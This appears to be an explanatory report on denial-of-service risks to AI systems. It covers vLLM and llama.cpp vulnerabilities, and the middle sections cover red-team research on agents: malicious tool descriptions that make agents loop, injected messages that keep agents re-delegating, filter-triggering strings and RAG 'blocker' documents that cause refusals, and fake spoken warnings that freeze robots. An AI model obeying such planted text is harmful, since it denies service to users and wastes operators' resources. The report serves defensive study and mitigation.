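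Traffic that no customer would send is strong evidence of intent. A person asking DeepSeek a question doesn't cause thousands of time servers to send it unrequested replies, so the reflection traffic that NSFOCUS recorded can't have come from users drawn by a popular launch. Commands telling a botnet to attack a particular address are stronger evidence because they show that the attacker chose the target, and XLab said it had observed such commands.

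A flood that follows a service to a new internet address can also suggest a deliberate attack, but it is persuasive only in combination with the type of traffic. After DeepSeek moved its services to a new address on January 28, NSFOCUS saw new floods arrive there the same day. Real customers would have followed the move too, because their software looks up the current address automatically.

Well-formed requests are harder to classify, since each one could be genuine. An operator can look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or software, start and stop together, or send requests and never collect the answers. It should also check its own records for maintenance, a new release or a fault at a supplier just before the trouble started. A sharp rise in traffic, error messages and user complaints can accompany either an attack or an accident.

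Even traffic shown to be coordinated may not be intended to deny service. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign involving about 15,000 accounts to copy its model through distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company traced a similar campaign to the Chinese developer MiniMax through technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. The company then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

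An attacker trying to overload the service would have had no reason to prefer the newest model's answers. Copying a model requires the service to stay up, so any slowdown that thousands of busy accounts cause for other users is a by-product. Requests made with a stolen key can also indicate the attacker's aim. In CrowdStrike's case, the varied requests and regular health checks suggest that someone was running a business. Long, repetitive requests whose answers nobody reads would suggest that the attacker wanted to run up the victim's bill.

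## Software flaws that crash inference servers

Some attacks exploit a programming error that lets a single request stop a server or use up its memory. The request doesn't need to produce a long answer and may never reach the model. Amplification attacks, by contrast, work against software that does what its developers intended.

Developers can patch a flaw that crashes the server so that a malformed request only gets an error message, and legitimate users usually lose nothing. No update can remove the computation that a long answer requires. The operator can only limit it, and some legitimate users will also reach that limit. Updating vLLM fixes the bugs below, but it doesn't by itself stop the Fill and Squeeze attack, which exploits the scheduler's normal rules.

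In a few cases, the patch for a software flaw is itself a limit on requests. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), vLLM accepted any number of prompts in one request until version 0.26.0 and created separate work for each. The developers treated this as a flaw, but the natural fix is to limit the number of prompts.

### Why one request can affect everyone

vLLM divides its work between processes, which the operating system runs separately. An API server receives requests and prepares the text. An engine process schedules the batch and runs the model through workers on the accelerators. If the API server stalls, nobody's new request gets in. If the engine crashes, every customer it was serving loses their answer, along with its KV cache.

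Besides a question, a request may include settings for the chat template (the pattern that arranges a conversation into a prompt), a required answer format, images, audio or tensors (the arrays of numbers that models calculate with). The server needs code to interpret each of these, and any of that code may contain a mistake. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, blames an early assumption that only trusted people would send requests, which was reasonable when most users were researchers running models on their own machines.

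### Unchecked options and malformed schemas

A shared international catalogue assigns CVE numbers to published flaws. In CVE-2025-62426, vLLM used the template settings before checking that they belonged to the template, so a request could switch on extra text processing inside the API server. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, explains that the API server can handle no other request until this processing finishes. Any authenticated user could therefore cause long delays. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw, which dated back to version 0.5.5.

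An operator who can't update immediately can filter requests before they reach vLLM and pass on only the fields the application uses. The shop's chatbot, for example, doesn't need to accept template settings from visitors.

CVE-2025-48942 is a flaw in how vLLM handled output schemas, which describe the fields a model's response should contain. A shop might use a schema to have the model return an order number and a delivery date in a format its own software can read. vLLM turns the schema into rules about which tokens the model may write. From version 0.8.0 until the fix in 0.9.0, an invalid schema caused an error that vLLM didn't handle, and the whole server shut down. MITRE's *vLLM DOS* (2025) lists ordinary user access as enough to cause this crash.

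Wiz's *CVE-2025-48942*, an AI-generated summary, traces the crash to vLLM's fallback from one library to another. When the first library rejected a schema, vLLM treated the schema as using an unsupported feature and passed it to the second library without checking it further. The fix added that check.

Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* (2026) lists four other denial-of-service flaws. Two involved other malformed fields, and two involved text searches that certain inputs make extremely slow, the old attack on worst-case performance. A program that checks requests can have the same weakness. Running the checks in a separate process with a time limit is therefore safer, because a bad schema then causes an error for one customer instead of making the server unavailable to everyone.

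### Three rounds of fixes for malformed embeddings

vLLM can let clients send embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, instead of text. CVE-2025-62164 arose because vLLM loaded these embeddings without enough checking, and PyTorch, the library it uses for calculations, skips some integrity checks by default. Malformed embeddings could make the server write outside the memory reserved for them. MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) says this could crash vLLM and might let an attacker run their own code on the machine.

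The record lists 0.11.1 as the fixed version, but that release only disabled the feature by default. Operators who re-enabled it were still vulnerable, as the maintainers acknowledged in OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026). They added the missing checks in version 0.13.0.

A later change to vLLM introduced another flaw. *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a timing error in versions from a 0.20.2 pre-release until 0.26.0. vLLM turned its checks for malformed tensors on and off through a setting shared by the whole process. When it handled several inputs at once, one could interfere with the setting while another still needed it, and a malformed tensor could get through.

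From version 0.11.1 onwards, leaving the feature off protects an application that sends only text. An operator who needs the feature should also isolate the server, for example by running it under an account that can't read the shop's customer records. Restarting a crashed server won't undo the damage if an attacker has already run code on it.

### When valid requests crash the engine

Many servers use speculative decoding to generate text faster. A small, fast model or similar component predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together instead of generating them one at a time.

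In CVE-2026-54234, certain combinations of requests made the checking step produce a token ID outside the vocabulary. When the model later used that ID, the worker on the accelerator crashed. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail*, published in July 2026, says the crash ended other clients' requests and took the service down until the worker restarted. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* covers the same flaw in the company's products that include vLLM. Red Hat says an attacker needs no login, and advises operators to let only trusted clients connect to the affected endpoints. It calls the requests "malformed", whereas the NVD entry calls them "frontend-legal", meaning they pass the server's input checks. The NVD description is more detailed and probably more accurate. If it is accurate, stricter input checks would not have helped. Switching off speculative decoding should avoid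 the crash until the operator can update, but answers will be slower.

Honest customers can also trigger this kind of bug. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38288* (2026) describes a bug in versions 0.18.0 to 0.19.1 that affected one method of speculative decoding and caused a crash whenever any request in the batch used one of several ordinary settings for controlling repetition. The developers had introduced the error while reorganising their code. A crash that follows a particular customer's request is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

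### Running out of memory

A compressed image takes up much more memory once a program has opened it. A 12-megapixel photo might be a 3-megabyte file, but at three bytes per pixel it needs 36 megabytes. Image libraries therefore usually limit the number of pixels they will accept.

In CVE-2026-116177, vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images and text, changed this limit for the whole process. Ferris reports that an attacker without a login could then send images that used up the server's main memory. The flaw affected versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, and 0.25.0 fixed it. He advises operators who cannot yet update to require authentication and restrict who can send images.

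A server can check a limit too late for it to help. vLLM limited audio uploads to 25 megabytes, but Red Hat (2026) recorded that from version 0.22.0 until 0.23.0 it read the whole file into memory before checking the size. For video, one route into the server enforced a maximum number of frames and another did not, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling in vLLM* (2026). A filter in front of the server can reject large files before vLLM reads them. A small compressed image can still take up a lot of memory once opened, so opening images in a separate process with its own memory cap is also worthwhile.

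Other serving programs have similar bugs. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026) describes one in LMDeploy, another open-source server, that lets attackers exhaust the server's memory without logging in.

### The llama.cpp flaws of November 2026

llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models on personal computers and small servers. Its optional RPC server lets several machines share the work of one model. On November 26, 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a missing memory check in this component. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that anyone who could connect to the RPC server could crash it or possibly run code on it, because it has no built-in authentication. The flaw affected builds b11450 to b12657. The developers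 had released the fix, build b12658, two days before the disclosure.

The project's documentation already described the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* and Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describe two earlier flaws in the same component that also let attackers run code.

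Some reported flaws in the RPC server had no accepted fix when researchers published them. In August 2026, a fix for one crash bug had still not been accepted, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026). Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) says the project's report on another flaw was closed automatically because nobody had responded. Updating the RPC server is therefore not enough. Operators who don't need it should leave it off, and others should restrict it to a private network of trusted machines.

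The same round of disclosures included CVE-2026-137057, which Faisal says lets anyone who can reach llama.cpp's ordinary server hang it and exhaust its memory. The error is in the code that handles grammars, which, like schemas, restrict the format of an answer. Build b12604 fixed it. The flaw is rated less severe than the RPC one but probably matters to more people, because it doesn't depend on a niche component.

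### How far to trust severity scores

The usual measure of a flaw's severity is CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. The main score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether they need a login, and how much a successful attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Flaw | Login needed, according to the score | Main effect | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template settings (CVE-2025-62426) | Yes | Long delays | 6.5 |
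| Output schemas (CVE-2025-48942) | Yes | Server shuts down | 6.5 |
| Embeddings (CVE-2025-62164) | Yes | Crash, possibly running code | 8.8 |
| Speculative decoding (CVE-2026-54234) | No | Engine crashes | 7.5 |
| Image memory (CVE-2026-116177) | No | Memory runs out | 7.5 |
| llama.cpp RPC server (CVE-2026-137567) | No | Crash, possibly running code | 9.8 |

The first two flaws have the same score even though one delays requests and the other shuts down the server. This version of the scale has only three levels of harm to availability (none, low and high), and assessors rated both as high. Assessors don't always distinguish low from high in the same way. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* gives another vLLM flaw only 5.3 and describes the result as a "temporary outage", but the speculative-decoding crash is also temporary if someone restarts the worker.

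Assessors also disagree about whether an attacker needs to log in. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the embeddings flaw as reachable without a login but scores it as if one were required. The incomplete fix later received its own CVE number, and NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) assumes no login and harm only to availability, which gives a score of 7.5 instead of the maintainers' 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* scores the video flaw at 7.5 and assumes no login, whereas Cybersecurity Help assumes a login and rates the risk as low.

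Both assumptions can be right, because vLLM requires an API key only if the operator sets one. But vLLM's security guide warns that the key protects only some endpoints and that operators shouldn't rely on it alone.

Suppose the shop runs its own vLLM server and only its website can connect to it. A visitor controls the text of a question, and perhaps a photo of a damaged parcel, while the shop's software writes the rest of the request. The visitor then can't exploit the schema and template flaws unless the website copies those fields from the visitor's browser. The visitor can still exploit an image flaw, even one scored as requiring a login, because the website supplies the key.

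The score also leaves out how long a restart takes. Ferris argues that 7.5 understates the practical harm of the image flaw because servers with accelerators are slow and expensive to restart. If a restart takes five minutes, an attacker who can crash the server at will needs only 12 requests an hour to keep it down, which almost any rate limit would allow.

None of these records documents an attack on a real service. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in May 2025 that someone had demonstrated the schema flaw, and in November 2025 it found no exploitation of the embeddings flaw. For the llama.cpp RPC flaw, ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) found no public exploit and no entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. These assessments were made within days of publication, and operators may mistake a deliberate crash for an ordinary one, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence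 that attackers aren't using these flaws.

### Restarts, gateways and updates

Automatic restart limits the damage from an occasional crash, and a second copy of the server can take over during the restart. But if a request crashes the first copy, software that automatically resends failed requests can send it to the second copy and crash that too. Such software should not resend a request that was running during a crash until someone has examined it.

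A gateway, a server that sits in front of vLLM, is a convenient place to check logins, remove unneeded fields, reject large files and block endpoints that the API key doesn't protect. Attackers can also target the gateway, so the operator has to keep it up to date as well as the server behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* reports two flaws in LiteLLM, a popular gateway for AI services, that could let anyone with an account take it over. Such gateways often store the keys for every AI provider a company uses. In November 2026, researchers disclosed five critical flaws in NGINX, a web server often used as a gateway, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX*.

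Updating promptly is hard because an operator who wants one security fix also gets every other change in the release. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors. Some updates introduce new flaws, as version 0.18.0 did with the crash in speculative decoding. An operator can reduce this risk by first sending a small share of traffic to the new version and keeping the old one ready. Of the versions named here, 0.26.0 is the earliest with fixes for all five vLLM flaws in the table, including the later gap in the embeddings checks.

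## Agents, documents and safety filters as ways to stop a service

Suppose the shop turns its chatbot into an agent that can look up parcels in a delivery company's system, read manufacturers' web pages and issue refunds. When a customer asks about a parcel, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request to the delivery company. The shop's software sends it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. If a guardrail checks every tool call, a question that needs three of them takes four calls to the main model and three to the guardrail.

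One input to an agent can set off many model calls. The attacker does not have to be a customer, because anyone who writes a tool's description, a product page or a review can supply text that the model reads. OverThink used such text to lengthen a single answer. Other attacks use it to make an agent repeat its work or refuse to work at all. Rate limits on customers do little against any of these attacks.

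### A tool that always needs another call

An agent's model learns what a tool does from the tool's text description. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which a tool's owner rewrites that text. The tool still returns the correct result in the end, but its description and status messages make the job look unfinished, so the agent keeps calling it and writes a lot of unnecessary text each time. The attacker has to control or impersonate a tool the agent already uses, but needs no access to the model or the user's question.

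The researchers tried this on six models with 464 tasks that normally need one tool. The attack raised average output from between 87 and 1,298 tokens per task to between 57,000 and 90,000. The headline increase of 658 times comes from Mistral Large on the set of tasks where it normally wrote only 87 tokens. The smallest increase, 66 times, came from ByteDance's Seed-32B, which wrote more than Mistral under attack (85,000 tokens to 57,000) but normally wrote 1,298.

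In 76–96% of attacked tasks, the agents made a long chain of calls and still answered correctly, compared with the 84–100% of tasks they normally solved. Safety models that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, probably because nothing in the text was harmful or off topic. The researchers had refined the tool's text with an automated search. A version without the search still resulted in 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, but fewer tasks succeeded.

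The attack also slowed an ordinary workload on the same server by 35–66% and raised peak KV cache use from typically below 1% to 35–74%. These experiments used a simulated agent whose tools returned prepared results. They show how the models respond to such a tool, but a commercial agent with its own limits might stop much sooner.

### Why a limit on each call does not limit the task

Zhou and colleagues capped every model call at 16,384 output tokens. The attack didn't need to break this limit, because six calls of 10,000 tokens each already add up to 60,000. If each call can produce up to *M* tokens and a task can take *n* calls, then

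output per task ≤ *n* × *M*.

Unless something also limits *n*, the task has no limit.

The number of tokens the model reads can grow even faster, because each call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each call adds *a* more, *n* calls read a total of

*np* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

In the shop example, the prompt is 1,500 tokens long and there are seven model calls, six that use the tool and one for the final answer. Each tool call adds 10,000 tokens, which every later call reads again, so the model reads 10,500 + 210,000 = 220,500 tokens in total. At the earlier example rates, these cost about 11 cents, compared with 9 cents for the 60,000 tokens of output. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and some agents shorten old results, so the actual bill may be lower.

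A task-wide budget covers everything the system does to answer one question, including tokens read and written, tool calls, guardrail checks and time. In the researchers' tests, a budget of 10,000 output tokens would have been almost eight times the highest average for ordinary tasks, and would have cut the attack's output by a factor of six to nine. Real tasks vary more than test questions, so the shop should set its budget from its own records and may need a larger one for some kinds of work.

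Zhou and colleagues found that limits on total tokens and tool calls capped the cost of the attack but did not reliably stop it. A malicious tool can use most of the budget and return its result just before reaching the limit. If it exceeds the limit, the task stops without an answer, so the attack costs the shop less but still denies service to the customer.

So the shop also needs to decide which tools to trust. If a parcel lookup normally takes one call and suddenly takes six, the shop can switch the tool off and tell customers that tracking is unavailable. It can also keep using the tool description it reviewed until someone approves a change. That review doesn't cover the status messages a tool sends while it runs, so the shop still has to watch the number of calls.

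### Agents that keep each other busy

Some systems use several agents that pass messages and jobs to one another. *Mobius Injection* (Liang et al., 2026) describes a message with no stopping condition, which agents keep processing and passing on. The researchers tested the attack on six agents, three of them coding agents, with 12 models. In the worst case, a single agent made 51 times as many calls as usual. When the attack affected several agents, the 95th-percentile delay grew by up to 229 times. Both figures are maxima, so they are weak evidence of the typical effect.

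The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a similar attack called CORBA, in which prompts copy themselves from one agent to the next. It also lists LeechHijack, which adds the attacker's computing jobs to an agent's work while the agent's output still looks normal. LeechHijack is closer to what MITRE calls resource hijacking.

A loop can last a long time while using few tokens. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recounts a case from another study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which someone other than the owner trapped two agents in a circular exchange for at least nine days. The agents used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. A single attacked task in *Beyond Max Tokens* used about as many in total. A spending alert would probably have missed the nine-day loop, but a limit on how long a task can run would have ended it. Agents that run continuously are particularly at risk of such loops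 because they can keep retrying a task while the user is away, as *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) points out.

An attacker can also make agents hand the same job back and forth. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack in which text planted on two websites made a research agent and a shopping agent keep delegating to each other. No single step looked unusual. The system's step limit stopped the loop and limited the resources it used, but the task failed with tool calls still unfinished, which corrupted the record of the run.

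Delegation can also multiply the number of agents. If each agent can start *b* helpers, and the helpers can do the same down to depth *d*, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

If each agent starts three helpers, a depth of three gives 40 agents and a depth of five gives 364. A depth limit prevents this growth, but only if each agent passes the current depth along with the job. If every agent starts counting from zero, two agents can pass a job back and forth indefinitely without reaching the limit. Forty agents with separate budgets of 10,000 tokens each could use 400,000, so helpers should draw on what remains of the original task's budget.

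### Images that trigger the most expensive model

Many systems that analyse video pass images through several specialised models. A traffic camera system might use one model to find people and vehicles, then run a face recogniser on each person and a number-plate reader on each vehicle. The plate reader's workload depends on how many vehicles the first model detects.

In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) altered images slightly so that the first model reported large numbers of objects that weren't there. They chose the type of object that would trigger the later step that needed the most computation. In one of their systems, processing a plate took about 32 times as much computation as processing a face.

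The largest increase in computation the paper reports is 2,407-fold. The researchers had full access to the models in that test, and the system used models they had not trained, so the number of false objects may not be realistic. When they had to prepare the images on a similar model instead, computation rose 3.6- to 58-fold. In a smart-home system, computation rose 870-fold but the delay only doubled, because a language model at the end already took most of the time. An operator who monitored only response times could have missed most of the extra computation.

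A more realistic test used a traffic system with fully trained models. The table shows how the system performed on ten images with different combinations of three common protections: processing plates in batches, raising the confidence threshold for detections, and dropping items when a queue is full.

| Images and protections | Images per second | Plates processed | Share of detections dropped |
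|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.578 | 6 | 0% |
| Attack, no protections | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0% |
| Attack, batches and higher threshold | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0% |
| Attack, batches and limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 96.7% |
| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 96.4% |

The system almost stopped without limited queues. Limiting the queues restored 50–69% of its normal speed, but only by discarding nearly all detections. Li and colleagues describe this as 96.7% data loss and argue that a real system would miss about the same share of passing vehicles. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the ordinary images contained only about six plates, so almost everything the queues dropped was false. The system would lose real vehicles at the same rate only if it dropped real and false detections equally often, which is plausible because the queue doesn't distinguish between them. In either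 case, an operator who monitored only images per second would see what looked like a good recovery.

In a separate test with 100 images, one altered image cut the average speed from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second. Processing images in batches and raising the threshold brought the speed back to 0.69, although these settings would probably speed up ordinary images too. These protections can therefore work against an occasional hostile image but not a steady stream of them.

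Li and colleagues propose a work budget for each path through the system, based on its usual share of the load, but did not test one. Such a budget would show the operator which path was under attack. If all images shared the budget, the system could still discard real vehicles. A separate limit for each image would prevent one hostile image from using up the others' allowance, but the limit would have to be high enough for an image of a busy street.

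### Filters and documents that cause refusals

Work budgets don't stop attacks that make a system do less work than usual. Gu and colleagues call this denial of action and treat it separately from attacks that slow models down, because it needs no extra computation. If the shop's chatbot refuses every question, it still responds quickly, and the bill for running it may fall.

An attacker can make a service refuse ordinary requests by triggering its safety filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short, harmless-looking text that would make a filter classify such requests as unsafe. About 30 characters of this text blocked more than 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3, an open safety model from Meta. The researchers also fine-tuned a ChatGPT model on 20 malicious examples, after which it refused 78% of requests.

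The 97% figure applies to an attacker who knows the filter's internal parameters and can change the template that an application adds to every user's question. The parameters of an open filter are public, but changing the template means breaking into the application or tricking someone into using a malicious template. An attacker with that access could also break the application directly. Safety refusals may take longer to diagnose, though, because staff are likely to suspect the users' questions or the filter before the template. Alerts for changes to the template and for a sudden rise in refusals would help.

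In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) found that an attacker could make such a system refuse to answer a particular question just by adding one "blocker" document to the collection. The document has to match the question closely enough for the search to select it, and then make the model decline to answer.

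*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes three ways to write the part of a poisoned document that causes the refusal. The attacker can include an explicit instruction, ask another model to write suitable text, or revise the text automatically until the system's answer resembles a refusal. The automatic method requires only the ability to send questions to the system, but the researchers who introduced it found that its documents were easy to detect. They left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

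A malicious product review might therefore stop the shop's chatbot from saying whether a snack contains nuts, while it still answers questions about parcels. The overall refusal rate would hardly change. The shop could answer questions about ingredients only from documents it has approved, and use reviews only for opinions. When the chatbot refuses an ordinary question, the shop's software could also try again without the outside passages. These retries should count towards the task's budget, or the attacker could use refusals to create extra work.

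Some agents stop because of simpler mistakes in their software. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (2024) tested agents that operate a phone's apps. One agent used certain characters to separate the items in a list, and if an app's name contained those characters, the agent could not recognise any of the apps after it. In other cases, text from a web page ended the task because the software mistook it for the agent's own command to stop. The researchers consider these flaws easy to fix with stricter parsing.

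### Robots that stop for false warnings

A robot that takes spoken instructions usually turns speech into text before a language model reads it, so the model may be unable to tell a colleague's warning from a recording. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety warnings into the transcripts of a simulated household robot. They used ordinary phrases, such as commands to stop or reports of an overheating motor, and did not tailor them to any model.

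The paper's highest success rate was 98.3%, for Gemini 3 Flash after three different warnings, all among the most effective. A single warning stopped it 74% of the time, and repeating the same warning three times raised this only to 80%. The researchers suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. Averaged over all 15 phrases and all the defences tested, the four models stopped in only 2–14% of trials, depending on the model and on how the audio reached it.

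All the defences were instructions in the model's prompt. Telling the model to distrust all audio cut the average rate of stops from 68% to 12% for the five most effective phrases, but it also cut the rate of response to real hazards to below 7% for all four models. One model, Qwen3-VL, mostly stopped freezing but kept acknowledging the warnings instead of continuing its task. It was disrupted in this or another way in 98% of its trials. Many trials without an attack were also disrupted, so the attack accounts for only about 32 percentage points.

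Steinberg and Gal recommend protections outside the model, such as verifying the speaker's voice before passing on the transcript. A temperature sensor could also check a claim about an overheating motor. They did not test these measures, but their results suggest that separating trusted and untrusted sources helps. Audio warnings stopped the robot in 2–4% of trials when its operator gave instructions through a separate text channel, compared with 5–14% when the instructions also came as audio.

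The experiments used no physical robot, and someone close enough to play a recording could often block the robot's path or unplug it. The attack would be more serious if someone compromised an online speech-to-text service that many robots share. Even then, a robot that stops for a false alarm usually loses working time, which is less harmful than the injury it may cause by ignoring a real one.

### What to do when a guardrail fails

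A guardrail that is itself a language model can take too long to reach a decision, and several agents may depend on it. In tests reported in *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), text planted in material that agents read made guardrail checks take up to 148 times as long. Other agents sharing an overloaded guardrail waited about two minutes.

A time limit prevents an endless wait, but the operator must decide what happens when it expires. A system that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open allows it. Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on an agent with ten online shopping tasks and a 30-second limit. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. When the system failed closed under attack, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. When the system failed open, the agent completed six, but in one of them it entered payment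 details and placed an order without the guardrail's review.

With only ten tasks, the difference between three, five and six is weak evidence. The blocked actions and the unreviewed payment are better evidence because they show that each rule can cause the harm its critics expect. In a separate test with several agents, an overloaded guardrail eventually let through malicious content that it would normally block.

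The case for failing closed is strongest when an action is hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting files. Fraud rates from normal operation can also understate the risk of failing open. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 is fraudulent. If the guardrail fails by accident and the shop approves 100 refunds without a check, there is about a 1% chance that any of them is fraudulent. If an attacker caused the failure, a fraudulent request is probably among them, because the attacker chose when the guardrail would fail.

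The argument for failing open (letting requests through when a guardrail fails) is that most requests are harmless and a guardrail can fail without an attack. If every failure blocks every action, a fault in one safety component shuts down the whole service, and an attacker can stop the service by overloading that component alone. Blocking can also cause harm, for example when a patient needs to know whether two medicines are safe together. Steinberg and Gal warn that frequent false alarms can weaken safety in the long run, since staff may learn to ignore them.

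Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under any fixed rule for timeouts. This is convincing if the rule treats all actions alike, as it did in their shopping test. The shop could instead let parcel lookups continue and hold refunds until the guardrail recovers or an employee checks them. With 2,000 questions a day, an hour's failure affects about 83 customers. If 2% of them want refunds, about two wait and the rest get answers. The shop would still have to choose the permitted lookups carefully, because even opening a web page can send customer data to whoever runs the site.

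This compromise works less well for an agent that mainly makes payments or controls machinery, since few of its actions are safe without a check. Such an agent should usually fail closed, and its operator can reduce failures by giving each agent its own share of the guardrail's capacity, so that a planted document mainly delays the agent that read it.

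## Flaws in on-device AI runtimes

If the shop moves its model into its mobile app, customers no longer share a chip with strangers. But the app depends on an on-device runtime to load and run a model file that may be two gigabytes or more. A bug in the runtime can let a malformed file crash the app, and a bug in the driver for the phone's AI chip can let an installed app crash the whole phone.

### From a model file to an answer

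ExecuTorch comes from the PyTorch project, LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite) from Google, and ONNX Runtime from Microsoft. Developers usually compile these three runtimes into their apps, while Core ML is part of Apple's operating systems. All four do roughly the same work, and untrusted data can enter at every step of it.

1. The runtime reads the model file, which contains the weights, the shape of each tensor and a list of operations. ExecuTorch and LiteRT use FlatBuffers, a format that lets a program read values straight from the file without converting it first. This saves time and memory, but a wrong position or length in the file can send the program to the wrong part of memory unless it checks every value.
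2. The runtime plans memory. Tensors that the model never needs at the same time can share space. An ExecuTorch file already contains the plan, including the size of each buffer and the place of each tensor within it. The app reserves buffers of those sizes, and the runtime checks that the tensors fit. Whoever wrote the file chose both the buffer sizes and the tensor shapes.
3. The runtime hands the operations to the hardware. Some run on the main processor. Others go through a backend, a component for one kind of hardware, which may pass them to a driver, the part of the operating system that controls a chip. Backends may read their own sections of the model file, so each needs its own checks. A malicious app may also be able to call the driver directly, without any model file.
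4. The runtime takes in the user's input, runs the operations and returns the result. The input may come from a stranger even when the model is trustworthy, for example if the app analyses a photo that someone sent to the phone's owner.

Apple normally handles the first three steps inside the system. Core AI, a new framework in iOS 27, gives developers more control over preparing, storing and scheduling their models, according to Crosley's *Core AI*.

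### The ExecuTorch flaws of 2025

In August 2025, Meta published four entries, CVE-2025-54949 to CVE-2025-54952, for memory errors in ExecuTorch that a malformed model file could trigger. OSV's *CVE-2025-54950* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds access, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it. OSV's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) covers a group of buffer overflows, in which data runs past the end of its space. Either kind of error could crash the runtime and might let an attacker run code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Executorch package* (2025) lists three more flaws in loading models, two of them integer overflows.

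An integer overflow occurs when a result is too large for the space a program has set aside for it and wraps round to a small number. A one-byte number can't exceed 255, so a program using one would calculate that 64 values of four bytes each need 0 bytes instead of 256. Its check that the values fit would then pass for any amount of available space, and it could write past the end of that space, over whatever came next in memory. Real runtimes use much larger numbers, but a hostile file can still make them overflow by specifying large enough tensor shapes.

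The OSV entries identify each fix by a source code change, not a release number, so a developer has to check whether the copy of ExecuTorch in an app includes that change.

### What the Trail of Bits review found

*PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) contains the most detailed public evidence on any of these runtimes. The three consultants, from the security company Trail of Bits, spent nine engineer-weeks on the code between January 12 and February 11, 2026, in a review commissioned by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF).

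They reported 42 findings, of which eight were high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. They classed 32 as failures to check data, six as undefined behaviour (operations whose result the programming language doesn't guarantee) and four as denial of service.

The most common mistake was arithmetic that could overflow when the runtime calculated sizes or checked limits. The runtime also did not always check values from the file before using them. Developers could switch off the main check when building the software, and the XNNPACK backend, which runs operations on the CPU, had no such check. One comparison was reversed, so it accepted buffers that were too small.

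The count of four understates the risk to availability. Judging by their titles, 14 findings involve a plain crash, an endless loop or unlimited memory use. The consultants rated 13 of these low and reserved the high rating for flaws that could corrupt memory or let an attacker run code. That ranking makes sense for security overall, but repeated crashes look the same to an app's users whatever their severity rating.

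Trail of Bits checked the fixes in late April 2026. ExecuTorch's developers had fully resolved 37 findings, partly resolved three and left two unresolved. They had also added a layer that validates a model's program when the runtime loads it.

Three of the five remaining findings concern availability:

- A model file can still request so much memory that the runtime crashes.
- XNNPACK can still enter an endless loop. The developers left this alone because the mistake is in XNNPACK itself, a separate project.
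- A tensor in the XNNPACK section can still have any number of dimensions, because the developers haven't agreed on a reasonable maximum.

The last of these resembles the problem of limiting answer length in the cloud, since too low a maximum would reject legitimate models. But the developers did accept such a limit to fix another endless loop, making the runtime count the instructions it executes and stop at a fixed number.

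Cygan and colleagues are convinced that more high-severity flaws remain in ExecuTorch, and their final report, from June 2026, still advises developers not to load models from untrusted sources. They had little time for such a large library. They did not review the parts that connect it to Android and iOS, or look closely at the backends for Core ML or for Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung chips, though many phones depend on these parts.

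### Evidence on other runtimes

Nothing comparable seems to have been published for the other three runtimes, so having fewer known flaws doesn't show that they are safer.

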